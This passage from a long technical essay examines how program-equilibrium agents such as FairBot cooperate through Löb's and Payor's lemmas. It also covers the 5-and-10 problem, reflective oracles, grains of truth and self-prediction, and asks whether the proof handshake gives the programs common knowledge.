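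A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* uses this to explain where values enter. The post calls □*x* → *x* "reliability", because it means that a belief in *x* is correct. The commenter prefers "hope for *x*". An agent with this property is willing to make *x* happen once it believes that *x* will happen, but it should be willing only if *x* is good. On this reading, □*x* → *x* is a value judgement that someone has built into the agent's policy. When *x* is bad, the commenter calls the property "harmful fatalism", in which the agent goes along with its destiny instead of choosing it.

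The comment gives an example outside logic, in which □*x* means that a prediction market gives *x* a high probability. If people respond by bringing *x* about, they make the prediction more accurate. This is useful if they want *x*, but if *x* is a disaster, they are helping to cause something they could have worked to prevent.

An agent that wants to avoid fatalism might do the opposite and make *x* false whenever it finds a proof of *x*. The commenter points out that this only prevents anyone from believing *x*, and doesn't prevent *x* itself. For example, suppose two programs in a game, A and B, each cooperate if and only if they find a proof that both will defect, and let *d* be the sentence "both defect". If there is a proof of *d*, both programs cooperate and *d* is false. If there is no proof, both defect and *d* is true. So *d* is true if and only if it has no proof, which makes it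 a sentence of the kind Gödel studied. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove *d*, so the programs never find the proof that would make them cooperate, and both defect and get 1 each.

The commenter reads Payor's lemma in a similar way, with a group in place of a single agent. No single member chooses what the group might hope for, and no programmer could have written it into the members beforehand. The members must first establish that they would act on the hope if they shared it, and then judge whether that is reason enough to act. The comment compares this to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay for a project only if enough others promise too. Signing one is easier than donating unconditionally. The lemma corresponds to the guarantee that the project gets its money if everyone signs.

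This is a sensible account of what these agents' rules express, though it doesn't show that FairBot makes a value judgement when it runs. FairBot's code contains no payoffs, so two FairBots would still cooperate even if mutual cooperation had a payoff of zero.

### Payor on encoding choice

In a passage labelled "on encoding choice", Payor tries to describe the kind of rule that would make the program itself the one choosing. He treats a program as a set of mechanisms, each with a condition for firing. FairBot has one mechanism, which produces cooperation, and it defects if that mechanism doesn't fire. The mechanisms that seem to him most like choices have the form "if I activate, will the outcome satisfy some property? if so I activate". Such a program takes its decision as given and then checks whether the result is good.

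The simplest attempt to turn that into logic fails. Let *m* be "the mechanism fires" and *g* be "the goal comes about", and suppose the mechanism fires exactly when *m* → *g* is true. If *m* were false, *m* → *g* would be true and the mechanism would have to fire, which is a contradiction. So *m* must be true, and *g* as well, whatever the goal is. No program can work like that. Payor says that this attempt leaves out the mechanism's use of a *model* of the consequences to make its choice.

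He then considers a mechanism that fires if and only if it *proves* *m* → *g*. This definition causes no trouble. It is the mechanism that Payor used to prove Löb's theorem, with *g* in place of *a*, and that proof showed that if the mechanism fires, *g* is provable. Conversely, a proof of *g* is easily extended to a proof of *m* → *g*, which makes the mechanism fire. So *m* ↔ □*g*.

The mechanism was meant to activate if activating would lead to the goal. Surprisingly, this result drops the "if I activate" condition, and the mechanism activates exactly when there is a proof that the goal will come about. If *m* is "A cooperates" and *g* is "B cooperates", *m* ↔ □*g* is the definition of FairBot. So a rule that seems to choose an action for its consequences is the same program as one that seems to act on a forecast.

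This is probably the best argument for Benson-Tilsen's impression. In the logic of provability, once a program's definition refers to its own action, we can't tell from what it does whether it is responding to "this would work" or to "this will happen".

However, we may learn more from it about proof than about choice. Payor also considers the version with □*m* → *g*, which supposes that someone has a model in which the mechanism fires, rather than that it actually fires. His own form of FairBot uses that version, but he thinks it may be a bit of a hack. He calls □*a* → *b* "a poor imitation of a counterfactual" and blames some of the difficulties with PrudentBot on using provability to represent consequences.

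*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* disagrees about the hack. In a program game, the opponent responds to what it can prove about A's action, not to the action itself, so a proof of A's cooperation is what has consequences. The paper would extend this even to single-player problems, by treating the surroundings as if they contained a copy of the player that acts once it proves an action to be right. It concedes that this may seem unnatural, but replies that carefully considered decisions are unnatural too, and that mostly "we just do stuff".

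For program games, the post's argument is the stronger one. B can see A's code but not what A does in the match. A's decision therefore affects B only through a prediction, and any rule for influencing B has to take B's prediction into account.

### What a defender of the separation can say

Yudkowsky's main worry was about people who believe something because of what believing it will do for them. FairBot doesn't do this. If PA is sound, everything FairBot proves is true, including the claim that B will cooperate. The search isn't biased towards good outcomes either, since the same kind of search leads two default cooperators to a correct proof that they will both defect. The two source codes determine whether a proof exists before either program runs, so FairBot never changes its beliefs to fit a plan.

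FairBot's rule is also fixed in its code from the beginning, and the proof of *b* uses it like any other fact about a program. A's proof includes a premise about A's own rule, just as an engineer's forecast of a room's temperature includes a premise about the thermostat. The forecast depends on the thermostat's setting, but that doesn't mean the engineer has confused forecasting with controlling.

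This is a good defence, but it works by leaving FairBot nothing to decide while it runs. The programmer decides earlier, when picking the rule. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes program equilibrium as an equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing which program to play. At that stage, prediction and decision are separate in the ordinary way. Neither programmer reads the other's submission before sending in their own, so the program A's programmer chooses can't change which one B's programmer submits. If A's programmer expects to face FairBot, then FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot would each get 2, and DefectBot would get 1. The programmer can compare these payoffs without circularity.

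The defence doesn't cover an agent that has to choose its own rule while reasoning about the other player, because the forecast depends on a rule the agent hasn't chosen yet. Salamon and Benson-Tilsen were talking about agents of that sort, and so was the commenter who said that a group's hopes can't be written into its members in advance.

In FairBot, then, Yudkowsky's distinction holds for the parts of the program and for the way it treats evidence, but the prediction isn't independent of the decision. When two FairBots, A and B, face each other, A's conclusion that B will cooperate is true only because A cooperates when it reaches such a conclusion, and A can't derive the conclusion without using that fact. A can know, independently of its own decision, what B would do *if* there were a proof that A cooperates, and Payor's version of the program needs only that.

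## Agents built with a separate predictor and chooser

FairBot's programmer picks its rule in advance, so the program has almost nothing left to choose when it plays. A programmer could instead build an agent that works out its own action, with the division of labour that Yudkowsky admires in Deep Blue. A predictor would work out what will happen, and a chooser would use the predictions to pick the action with the best result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether such an agent can cooperate depends on what the predictor passes to the chooser.

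### Why a fixed prediction leads to defection

Suppose A's predictor reports a single number, *q*, the probability that B cooperates. A's average payoffs are then:

- for defecting, 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*
- for cooperating, 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is, so a more accurate predictor doesn't help. If both players work this way, both defect, and both predictors can correctly output *q* = 0.

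To decide whether to cooperate, A needs to predict the probability *q*₁ that B cooperates if A does, and the probability *q*₂ that B cooperates if A defects. Cooperating earns 2*q*₁ on average and defecting earns 1 + 2*q*₂, so A should cooperate when *q*₁ exceeds *q*₂ by more than 1/2.

For example, suppose A thinks that B probably reasons as it does, and gives the four outcomes these probabilities:

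| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **A defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The same beliefs can lead A to cooperate or defect, depending on which probabilities its chooser receives. B cooperates with probability 0.5 overall, but with probability 0.9 when A cooperates and 0.1 when A defects. A chooser that receives only the overall probability expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects. A chooser that receives the two conditional probabilities expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

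Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, discuss a game with the same payoffs between two exact copies of an agent, and connect it with the long philosophical dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause, so it treats B's action as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory, partly because it allows for cooperation.

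An agent with conditional predictions still has a separate predictor and chooser, but the predictor has to take the agent's own action as an input.

### Choosing by proof

An agent that can read its opponent's code can look for proofs of its conditional predictions. The more ambitious agent in *Comparing Payor & Löb* does this and takes the action with the best consequence it can prove. Against CooperateBot, it proves "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 3", so it defects and gets 1 more than FairBot would. Against DefectBot, it proves that it would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects again. The agent has no built-in rule about cooperation, so it could also play other games.

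The trouble comes from the logical "if", which makes "if *x*, then *y*" true whenever *x* is false. An agent that can prove it won't do something can therefore prove "if I do it, then *y*" for any *y*.

The *5-and-10 problem* shows how badly this design can fail. An agent takes either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and gets its value. The agent knows its own code and the rules, and it searches for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

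This apparently foolproof design may fail because of the sentence S, "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. □S → the agent takes the five. This is its rule, since 5 is more than 0.
2. If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, by the rules of the situation.
3. If the agent takes the five, it doesn't take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true.
4. If the agent takes the five, S is true, from lines 2 and 3.
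5. □S → S, from lines 1 and 4.
6. S, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves S, and the agent takes the five. PA has proved nothing false. The sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the logical sense of "if", because the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent doesn't take the ten because it has proved this sentence.

A writer in the forum thread *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent like this is hard-coded to search for one arbitrary sentence rather than the best action, so it will either take the five or run forever. The objection is fair for an agent that looks only for S, but the agent above still fails, even though it considers every pair of payoffs and takes the ten by default.

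The objector is right, though, that the details of the search matter. Suppose the agent collected every proof and compared the highest payoff it had proved for each note. It can easily prove from the rules that the ten is worth 10, and nothing in the problem is worth more, so if PA is sound, it takes the ten. An agent that stops at the first payoff it proves for each note is not guaranteed to take the ten.

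### Keeping the agent from proving what it will do

The usual fix is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

With this extra rule, PA doesn't prove S, provided PA is consistent. If PA did prove S, it would prove that the agent gets 0 if it takes the ten. PA can also prove that the agent gets 10 if it takes the ten, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would find that proof and take the ten. PA can prove the result of any finished calculation, so it would also prove that the agent does take the ten, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, the agent never finds a proof that would trigger the extra rule.

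The repair has a cost in program games, because an opponent that uses PA can't prove what the agent will do either. Suppose A has the extra rule and B is FairBot. There are only two actions, so a proof that A cooperates is also a proof that A doesn't defect. If there were such a proof, A would find it and defect. A consistent PA therefore never proves that A cooperates, and FairBot defects. A gets 1 at best. The handshake needs exactly the kind of proof that the repair rules out. (A FairBot that searches in PA+1 isn't blocked in the same way, because PA+1 can prove that A's extra rule never applies.)

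Agents that use probabilities need a similar precaution. The probability that B cooperates, given that A does, is the probability that both cooperate divided by the probability that A cooperates, so it is undefined if A is certain to defect. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to give every action some probability above zero, whatever has happened so far. They call this a "grain of uncertainty".

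This allows A to be 99.9 per cent sure that it will defect. But its estimate of what would happen if it cooperated then depends entirely on the remaining 0.1 per cent, and the hypotheses under which it cooperates may be strange. If they are, A can go wrong in the same way as the agent that took the five, even though every probability it needs is defined.

### The quant and the manager

In a comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, Payor describes trying to write a chooser directly for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The chooser defects if defecting leads the opponent to cooperate. Otherwise, it cooperates if cooperating leads the opponent to cooperate, and defects if not. Written with the ordinary "if" of logic, the rule is that *a* is true when PA proves *a* → *b* but doesn't prove not-*a* → *b*.

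If B is FairBot, so that *b* ↔ □*a*, the level-by-level calculation gives:

| Level | □(not-*a* → *b*) | □(*a* → *b*) | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | false | false |

All the □ sentences are false from level 3 onwards, so both programs defect and get 1. To cooperate, FairBot would need a proof that A cooperates. That requires proving that A finds no proof that it can defect and still get 3, and PA can't prove that any such search fails. Payor gives a similar explanation, that it is hard for the agent or anyone else to establish that the agent won't find some clever reason to defect.

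The result also follows from a theorem by Barasz and colleagues, because Payor's chooser exploits CooperateBot. Under the theorem, a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot.

Payor then suggested limiting the search. Once the agent had a proof of mutual cooperation, it would search somewhat longer for a proof that the opponent would still cooperate if it defected, and then stop. The opponent would know how far to check before relying on the agent's cooperation. Payor had not properly tested the idea and said it could easily fail.

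In the same discussion, the post's author proposed an agent that divides the work more explicitly between a "quant", who writes reports, and a "manager", who acts on them. A complete report gives the opponent's response to each of the agent's actions, so there are four possible reports in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The manager cooperates if, according to the report, the opponent will do whatever the agent does, and defects otherwise.

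The quant searches through proofs in an order that depends on an unknown random seed and outputs the first complete report it proves. For any particular seed, you can run the agent to see what it does. The author says you have to assume the theory is consistent to prove that the agent takes the same action for every seed, because an inconsistent theory would prove all four reports.

If PA is consistent and the cooperative report has a proof, no other report has one. This needs an argument because, in the example of the two notes, a consistent theory proved conflicting claims about the ten. Suppose the quant could prove two different reports about the agent, whatever the seed. The reports disagree about what follows from at least one action, so together they prove that the agent never takes that action. Suppose also that one of them is the report on which the manager cooperates. Then the agent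 cooperates if the seed puts that report first and defects if the seed puts the other first. It therefore takes each action for some seed, which contradicts the claim that it never takes one of them.

PA can't prove its own consistency, so the author wondered whether the proofs that matter should assume it. The author also wanted to describe the quant and the manager as an algorithm before looking for a formula. The proposal separates prediction from decision more clearly than FairBot does, but the author hasn't yet shown that two such agents would cooperate.

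Another commenter pointed out that real searches run out of time, so the manager also needs a rule for incomplete reports. If the agent defects whenever it fails to prove that the opponent would punish it, a slow agent will defect against cleverer programs that would in fact punish it. The commenter suggested that the agent instead defect against a cooperative opponent only when it can prove that the opponent would not punish it.

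### Can someone who is still deciding predict her own choice?

The "playing chicken" repair keeps an agent from *proving* what it will do, but the agent can still assign probabilities to its own actions. Philosophers have debated whether to rule out those probabilities too. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a theory of decision should not contain probabilities for the options the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, so someone who is still deciding what to do can't also forecast her choice.

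One of their arguments is about betting. On a common view, a person's degree of belief in something is the rate at which she would bet on it. Someone choosing between the five-dollar note and the ten-dollar note would pay up to $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if she takes the five, because she could then take the five and still come out with at least $10. She wouldn't pay anything for a ticket that pays only $4 if she takes the five, because the five and the ticket together come to less than the ten. Her betting rate is 75 per cent in the first case and zero in the second. The rate depends on how much the bet would change her reasons for acting, so it doesn't measure how likely she thinks she is to take the five.

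Another argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own actions don't help it choose. In the earlier table, A expected 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Those figures depend on what B does given each of A's actions. They would be the same if A assigned its own cooperation a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, as long as *q*₁ and *q*₂ didn't change.

James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek defend self-prediction against these arguments. Joyce says the betting argument relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. In his view, a person's belief about her own decision tends to bring about that decision, which is why the belief seems paradoxical. Such beliefs help explain how a decision leads to an action, but they don't justify the action. Rabinowicz examines both arguments and concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Hájek reverses Levi's slogan and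 says that deliberation "welcomes" prediction.

The betting argument seems to prove too little. If offering someone a bet changes what she will do, the bet is a poor measure of what she believed before, but she may still have believed something. The argument from uselessness is stronger, though it applies only to the action under consideration. A person with several decisions ahead may need to predict the later ones to make the first, as Salamon does when she plans a blog post.

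Two of the designs in Meulemans and colleagues' paper illustrate this difference. Both agents have a model that predicts their own actions. One plans every future action and ignores these predictions when it chooses. The other plans only one step ahead, so it has to rely on predictions of its own later behaviour to judge where each step will lead.

Spohn himself later moved closer to the kind of reasoning that makes A cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues base their account of stable behaviour partly on his 2003 "dependency equilibria", in which the players' actions can depend on each other. They report that he defended these equilibria as rational, using a decision theory that allows causal links between the players' decision processes.

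### Two agents that can predict each other

So far, the agent's opponent has followed a simple rule. It is harder to see how two equally complex agents could each predict the other. In *Matching Pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict perfectly, no outcome is consistent. Whatever they choose, one player would have done better to switch and could have predicted that. Binmore concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

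Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, get around this by allowing random answers. Their oracle, another imaginary device, answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than *p* and "no" if it is less. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a "yes".

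This last provision prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these requirements for every program that is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, this time about sets of probabilities instead of sentences.

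An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, called 0 and 1, by asking one question:

1. Scale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Write a program that works out the payoff from each action, with the other players' programs left as they are.
3. Let the program output 1 with probability (payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0 + 1)/2.
4. Ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and take action 1 if the answer is "yes".

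The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher average payoff. If both actions have the same average payoff, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's action random too. In Matching Pennies, each player ends up choosing heads half the time, so neither can do better by choosing differently.

In general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, since each takes an action that is best given what the others do. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle with which the agents play it.

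They don't discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their method is easy to apply to it. Let action 1 be defecting, and divide the payoffs by 3. If B cooperates with probability *q*, A's scaled payoff is (1 + 2*q*)/3 for defecting and 2*q*/3 for cooperating. The difference is 1/3, so the program in step 3 outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is greater than 1/2 for every *q*, so the oracle always answers "yes", and A defects. B defects for the same reason, and each gets a payoff of 1 before scaling. Neither agent's choice is random, because the two actions never have equal payoffs.

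The two agents do worse than a pair of FairBots even if they are exact copies with perfect knowledge of each other's behaviour. This is because the agent varies its own action in step 2 but keeps B's program fixed, so even with correct predictions it compares 1 + 2*q* with 2*q* for the same *q*. Fallenstein and colleagues chose this method because they wanted a foundation for classical game theory, with causal decision theory as the rule for choosing.

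### Learning what an equal will do

A reflective oracle gives each agent its predictions. An agent that must instead learn about its opponent from experience needs to start with a set of possible strategies and assign each a probability. It can learn to predict the opponent if the opponent's real strategy has a probability above zero, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*.

The condition is hard to meet when the opponent is also learning. If A's best strategy isn't on B's list, B can add it, but this changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best strategy, which may now be missing from A's list. If A adds that strategy, A's best strategy changes too, and so on.

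*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the process does stop. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then always defect, or will always defect as soon as its opponent does. The best reply to any such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, such as defecting one round before the other player probably will. The strategies each player considers possible therefore already include the one the other will use.

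Their general solution is to let all the strategies consult the same reflective oracle. The resulting list includes both every strategy that an ordinary program can follow and the best replies to beliefs about the list itself. Players who repeat a known game forever come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, players can also approach one if they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a program could approximate a suitable oracle by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody could tell when they had settled.

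This explains how equals can come to predict each other, but it doesn't restore cooperation by Löb's theorem. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although players in a repeated game may cooperate because they fear later punishment. The solution also depends on everyone having the same oracle. Different oracles can correspond to different equilibria, so in a game with several equilibria, two players with different oracles might each prepare for one that the other isn't playing.

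*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a version of AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. The original AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is learning about. The new version, joint AIXI, uses one model to predict its actions and observations together, as a single sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter found that this can keep joint AIXI from learning even a trivial fact. Suppose each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this, whereas the original AIXI learns it. The result is limited, because no program can generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices. It still shows why a grain of truth matters for self-prediction. Joint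 AIXI's own behaviour is too complex for any hypothesis on its list, so the usual guarantee that it will learn doesn't apply.

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single model for the agent and its surroundings, but they build lists of hypotheses that do contain the agent. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including what the agent will do. When the agent considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates, and if B resembles it, B tends to cooperate in those universes too.

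Self-prediction alone doesn't produce this effect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about everything else behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that keeps the two apart. It defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. To cooperate, the agent has to believe that its action is evidence about B's.

They argue that such beliefs are reasonable, because agents often have a common origin or arrive at the same solution to a problem. They also prove that an agent that favours simpler universes will always see some connection of this kind on average, since it takes less information to describe two similar agents than two unrelated ones. But with the payoffs used here, A's cooperation has to raise the probability of B's by more than one half, and a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee a connection that strong.

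## Does the handshake give the programs common knowledge?

Two FairBots each have a proof that both will cooperate, so they don't have to estimate how alike they are. Because the proof depends only on the two source codes, each can work out that the other has it too. This resembles common knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen brought up the handshake while asking how two agents of comparable complexity could ever have common knowledge, even in theory. Whether the programs have it depends on how common knowledge is defined and on what it means for a program to know something.

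### Four definitions

A fact is mutual knowledge at level 1 if everyone knows it, at level 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is usually defined as mutual knowledge at every level.

The higher levels can make a practical difference. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates this with the muddy children puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks her own forehead may be clean, and if it were, Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know that anyone was muddy. So the fact is mutual knowledge at level 1 but not at level 2. If their father keeps asking whether either of them can prove their own forehead is muddy, they keep saying no. If he first announces that at least one child is muddy,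 both say no once and then yes, because each reasons that if they were clean, the other would have said yes the first time. Both already knew what he announced, but the announcement makes it mutual knowledge at level 2. With *k* muddy children, they need level *k*, and they have only level *k* − 1 until the father makes his announcement.

Robert Aumann defined common knowledge through the states of the world that people consider possible. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that a chain of such possibilities can reach, starting from the true state. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, gives an example in which a stranger is an old woman. Alice has learned only that the stranger is a woman, and Bob only that the stranger is old. Alice thinks the stranger might be a young woman. If that were true, Bob would know only that the stranger is young,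 and would think it might be a young man. The chain therefore reaches a young man, so neither the stranger's sex nor the stranger's age is common knowledge. This definition agrees with the definition by levels, since each link in the chain corresponds to one more "knows that".

Under the *fixed-point* definition, *x* is common knowledge if and only if everyone knows both *x* and that *x* is common knowledge. This one circular sentence replaces the endless list of levels. Gilbert Harman suggested the definition, and Jon Barwise made it precise. In *Three views of common knowledge* (2016, reprinted from the 1980s), Barwise calls it the best analysis of the ordinary idea and denies that it is equivalent to the definition by levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several later authors proved that the two are equivalent under the standard assumptions about knowledge.

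David Lewis started from the event that makes something common knowledge, such as a public announcement. He called it a *basis*. In his account, a basis makes *x* common knowledge if it meets three conditions:

- Everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds.
- The basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe it holds.
- The basis indicates *x* to everyone.

The people must also know that they share standards of reasoning and background information. All the levels then follow from these few conditions. Lewis wrote about reasons to believe, not beliefs that people actually form, so nobody has to think infinitely many thoughts.

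### Why messages don't produce it

Common knowledge is hard to create by sending messages. The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack problem*, which Gray posed in 1978. Two generals, Row and Column, camp on separate hills above a valley held by the enemy. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger who must cross the enemy camp and may be captured.

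Suppose Row sends a message proposing to attack. If it arrives, Column knows about the plan, but Row doesn't know that Column knows, so Column sends a reply. If the reply arrives, both know that the first message got through, but Column doesn't know that Row knows this. Row can send a confirmation, but then Row doesn't know whether it arrived. After *m* messages have arrived, the first one's arrival is mutual knowledge at level *m* − 1 but not at level *m*, so no finite number of messages makes it mutual knowledge at every level.

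This rules out any plan that is certain to avoid a lone attack. Suppose the generals plan to attack after ten messages have arrived. The general who sends the tenth can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack even if it didn't. The other general must then attack too, so nine messages would have been enough. By the same argument, eight would have been enough, then seven, and so on until the generals would have to attack without sending any messages, which by assumption they had no plan to do.

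Halpern and Moses proved two theorems behind this result, which *Common knowledge revisited* restates. First, in any correct solution, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, if delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* makes the second point by saying that it can never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered.

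### What the handshake yields

Suppose we say that a program knows *x* if its theory proves *x*, and that both programs use PA. "Everyone knows *x*" then amounts to □*x*. Let *e* be the sentence "both programs cooperate", which PA proves for two FairBots. Necessitation does the rest:

1. *e*, by the handshake.
2. □*e*, by necessitation from line 1.
3. □□*e*, by necessitation from line 2.
4. □□□*e*, by necessitation from line 3, and so on.

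Each line from line 2 onwards is true as well as provable, because it asserts only that a certain proof exists, and the line before it supplies that proof. So *e* is mutual knowledge at every level, which is the definition of common knowledge.

The fixed-point definition gives the same result. It becomes *c* ↔ □(*e* and *c*), and one solution is □*e*. Substituting □*e* for *c* on the right gives □(*e* and □*e*), which is equivalent to □*e* and □□*e*. Since □*e* implies □□*e* by internal necessitation, this reduces to □*e*.

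The fixed point theorem of GL rules out any other solution, because *c* appears only inside a □ on the right. Löb's theorem also shows this directly. Let *y* be the sentence □*e* → *c*.

1. □*y* → (□□*e* → □*c*), by distribution.
2. □*y* → (□*e* → □*c*), from line 1, because □*e* implies □□*e*.
3. (□*e* and □*c*) → *c*, from the equation.
4. □*y* → (□*e* → *c*), from lines 2 and 3. This is the sentence □*y* → *y*.
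5. □*e* → *c*, by Löb's theorem.
6. *c* → □*e*, from the equation.
7. *c* ↔ □*e*, from lines 5 and 6.

So "it is common knowledge that both cooperate" means only "there is a proof that both cooperate", because every higher level of the infinite hierarchy follows from the lowest.

On a generous reading, the handshake solves the generals' problem. The generals could never reach every level of mutual knowledge, but the programs get all the levels from one finite proof, without sending any messages beyond their source codes.

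The derivation doesn't use anything about programs or cooperation. It works for any sentence that PA proves, so by this standard "2 + 2 = 4" is common knowledge in exactly the same way as *e*. For every sentence *x*, if □*x* is true, then so are □□*x*, □□□*x* and the rest. The model therefore can't represent Alice and Bob's situation, where both know something that isn't common knowledge, so finding common knowledge in the model tells us very little.

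Halpern and Moses point out that when several processors share one memory, and their knowledge consists of what is in that memory, "someone knows", "everyone knows" and "it is common knowledge" are equivalent. Two FairBots that use PA are similar, because they are in effect one prover. Possible-worlds models of GL give the same result. In these models, any world that can be reached through a chain of visible worlds is itself visible, so following Aumann's chains adds no new worlds.

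The sceptical reading is closer to the truth about the levels. The handshake does achieve something, since we needed Löb's theorem to show that *e* has a proof at all. But once *e* has a proof, the levels follow from the shared theory.

### Two provers with different theories

An obvious remedy is to give the programs different theories. Suppose A uses theory S and B uses theory T, both containing PA, and "everyone knows *x*" means that S and T both prove *x*. Someone can then know *x* without everyone knowing it. For example, if S is PA+1 and T is PA, A can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but B can't.

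But anything that everyone knows is still common knowledge. If T proves *x*, the proof can be checked in PA, so S, which contains PA, can prove that T proves *x*. Likewise, if S proves *x*, T can prove that S proves *x*. The same argument gives every further level.

Two such provers therefore need only two things to have common knowledge of their cooperation. First, each theory must prove *e*. This is guaranteed if the theories meet the condition that Barasz and colleagues gave for FairBots with different proof systems, which is that both contain a common system that can prove they both contain it. Second, each program must have a correct description of the other's axioms. If A's description of B lists the axioms of PA+1 when B uses PA, A's proofs about what B can prove are about a different program.

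To represent Alice and Bob, we have to make some of the axioms secret. Alice gets the axiom "Bob is muddy" and Bob gets the axiom "Alice is muddy". Each knows that the other has an axiom about what he or she sees, but not which axiom it is. Both can prove that someone is muddy, but Alice can't prove that *Bob* can prove it, because as far as she can tell, his axiom could be "Alice is clean". This restores the difference between level 1 and level 2. People are usually in this position, since much of what they know comes from private experience. In the usual program game, the programs exchange source code, which removes all such secrets.

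*A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow 2025) gives a theory that allows for this difference. The theory extends PA so that it can express what any number of agents believe. Every agent believes whatever the theory proves and draws the logical consequences of its beliefs, but may also have beliefs that the others lack. Gorbow defines common belief by a fixed point, so that *x* is common belief in a group when all its members believe *x* and believe that *x* is common belief. Because the agents' beliefs can differ, common belief no longer reduces to a single agent's belief. Gorbow uses Löb's theorem, much as in the derivation above, to show that any two formulas that provably satisfy this definition are equivalent.

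In Gorbow's theory every theorem is automatically a common belief, although no axiom mentions common belief. He doesn't discuss program games, but the result applies to them. For two particular FairBots, *e* is a theorem of arithmetic, so it is a common belief. But "Your opponent is this program" is not a theorem of arithmetic, so the agents need some other way to come to believe it in common.

### What the programs have from the start

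The natural basis for common knowledge here is the exchange of source code. Lewis's conditions require that each program have reason to believe the exchange took place, that the exchange indicate to each that the other also has reason to believe this, and that it indicate to both that they will cooperate. The handshake establishes only the third condition, by deriving *e* from the two codes. The rules of the program game stipulate the first two.

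The formal definition leaves this stipulation implicit. Barasz and colleagues represent a player by a formula with a blank for a number, and a match fills the blank with the number that encodes the opponent. Every sentence about a match is therefore about programs that have already received each other's code. B's code must also describe a program that reads A's code and responds to it, or A would have nothing to prove about B's response.

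We can test how much depends on this by letting B doubt that its code reached A. Suppose A is FairBot, but may receive a blank page instead of B's code, and defects if it does. B is also FairBot, and it has certainly received A's code. Let *r* be the sentence "A received B's code". Since *r* concerns an event in the world, PA proves nothing about it either way. The two rules are now:

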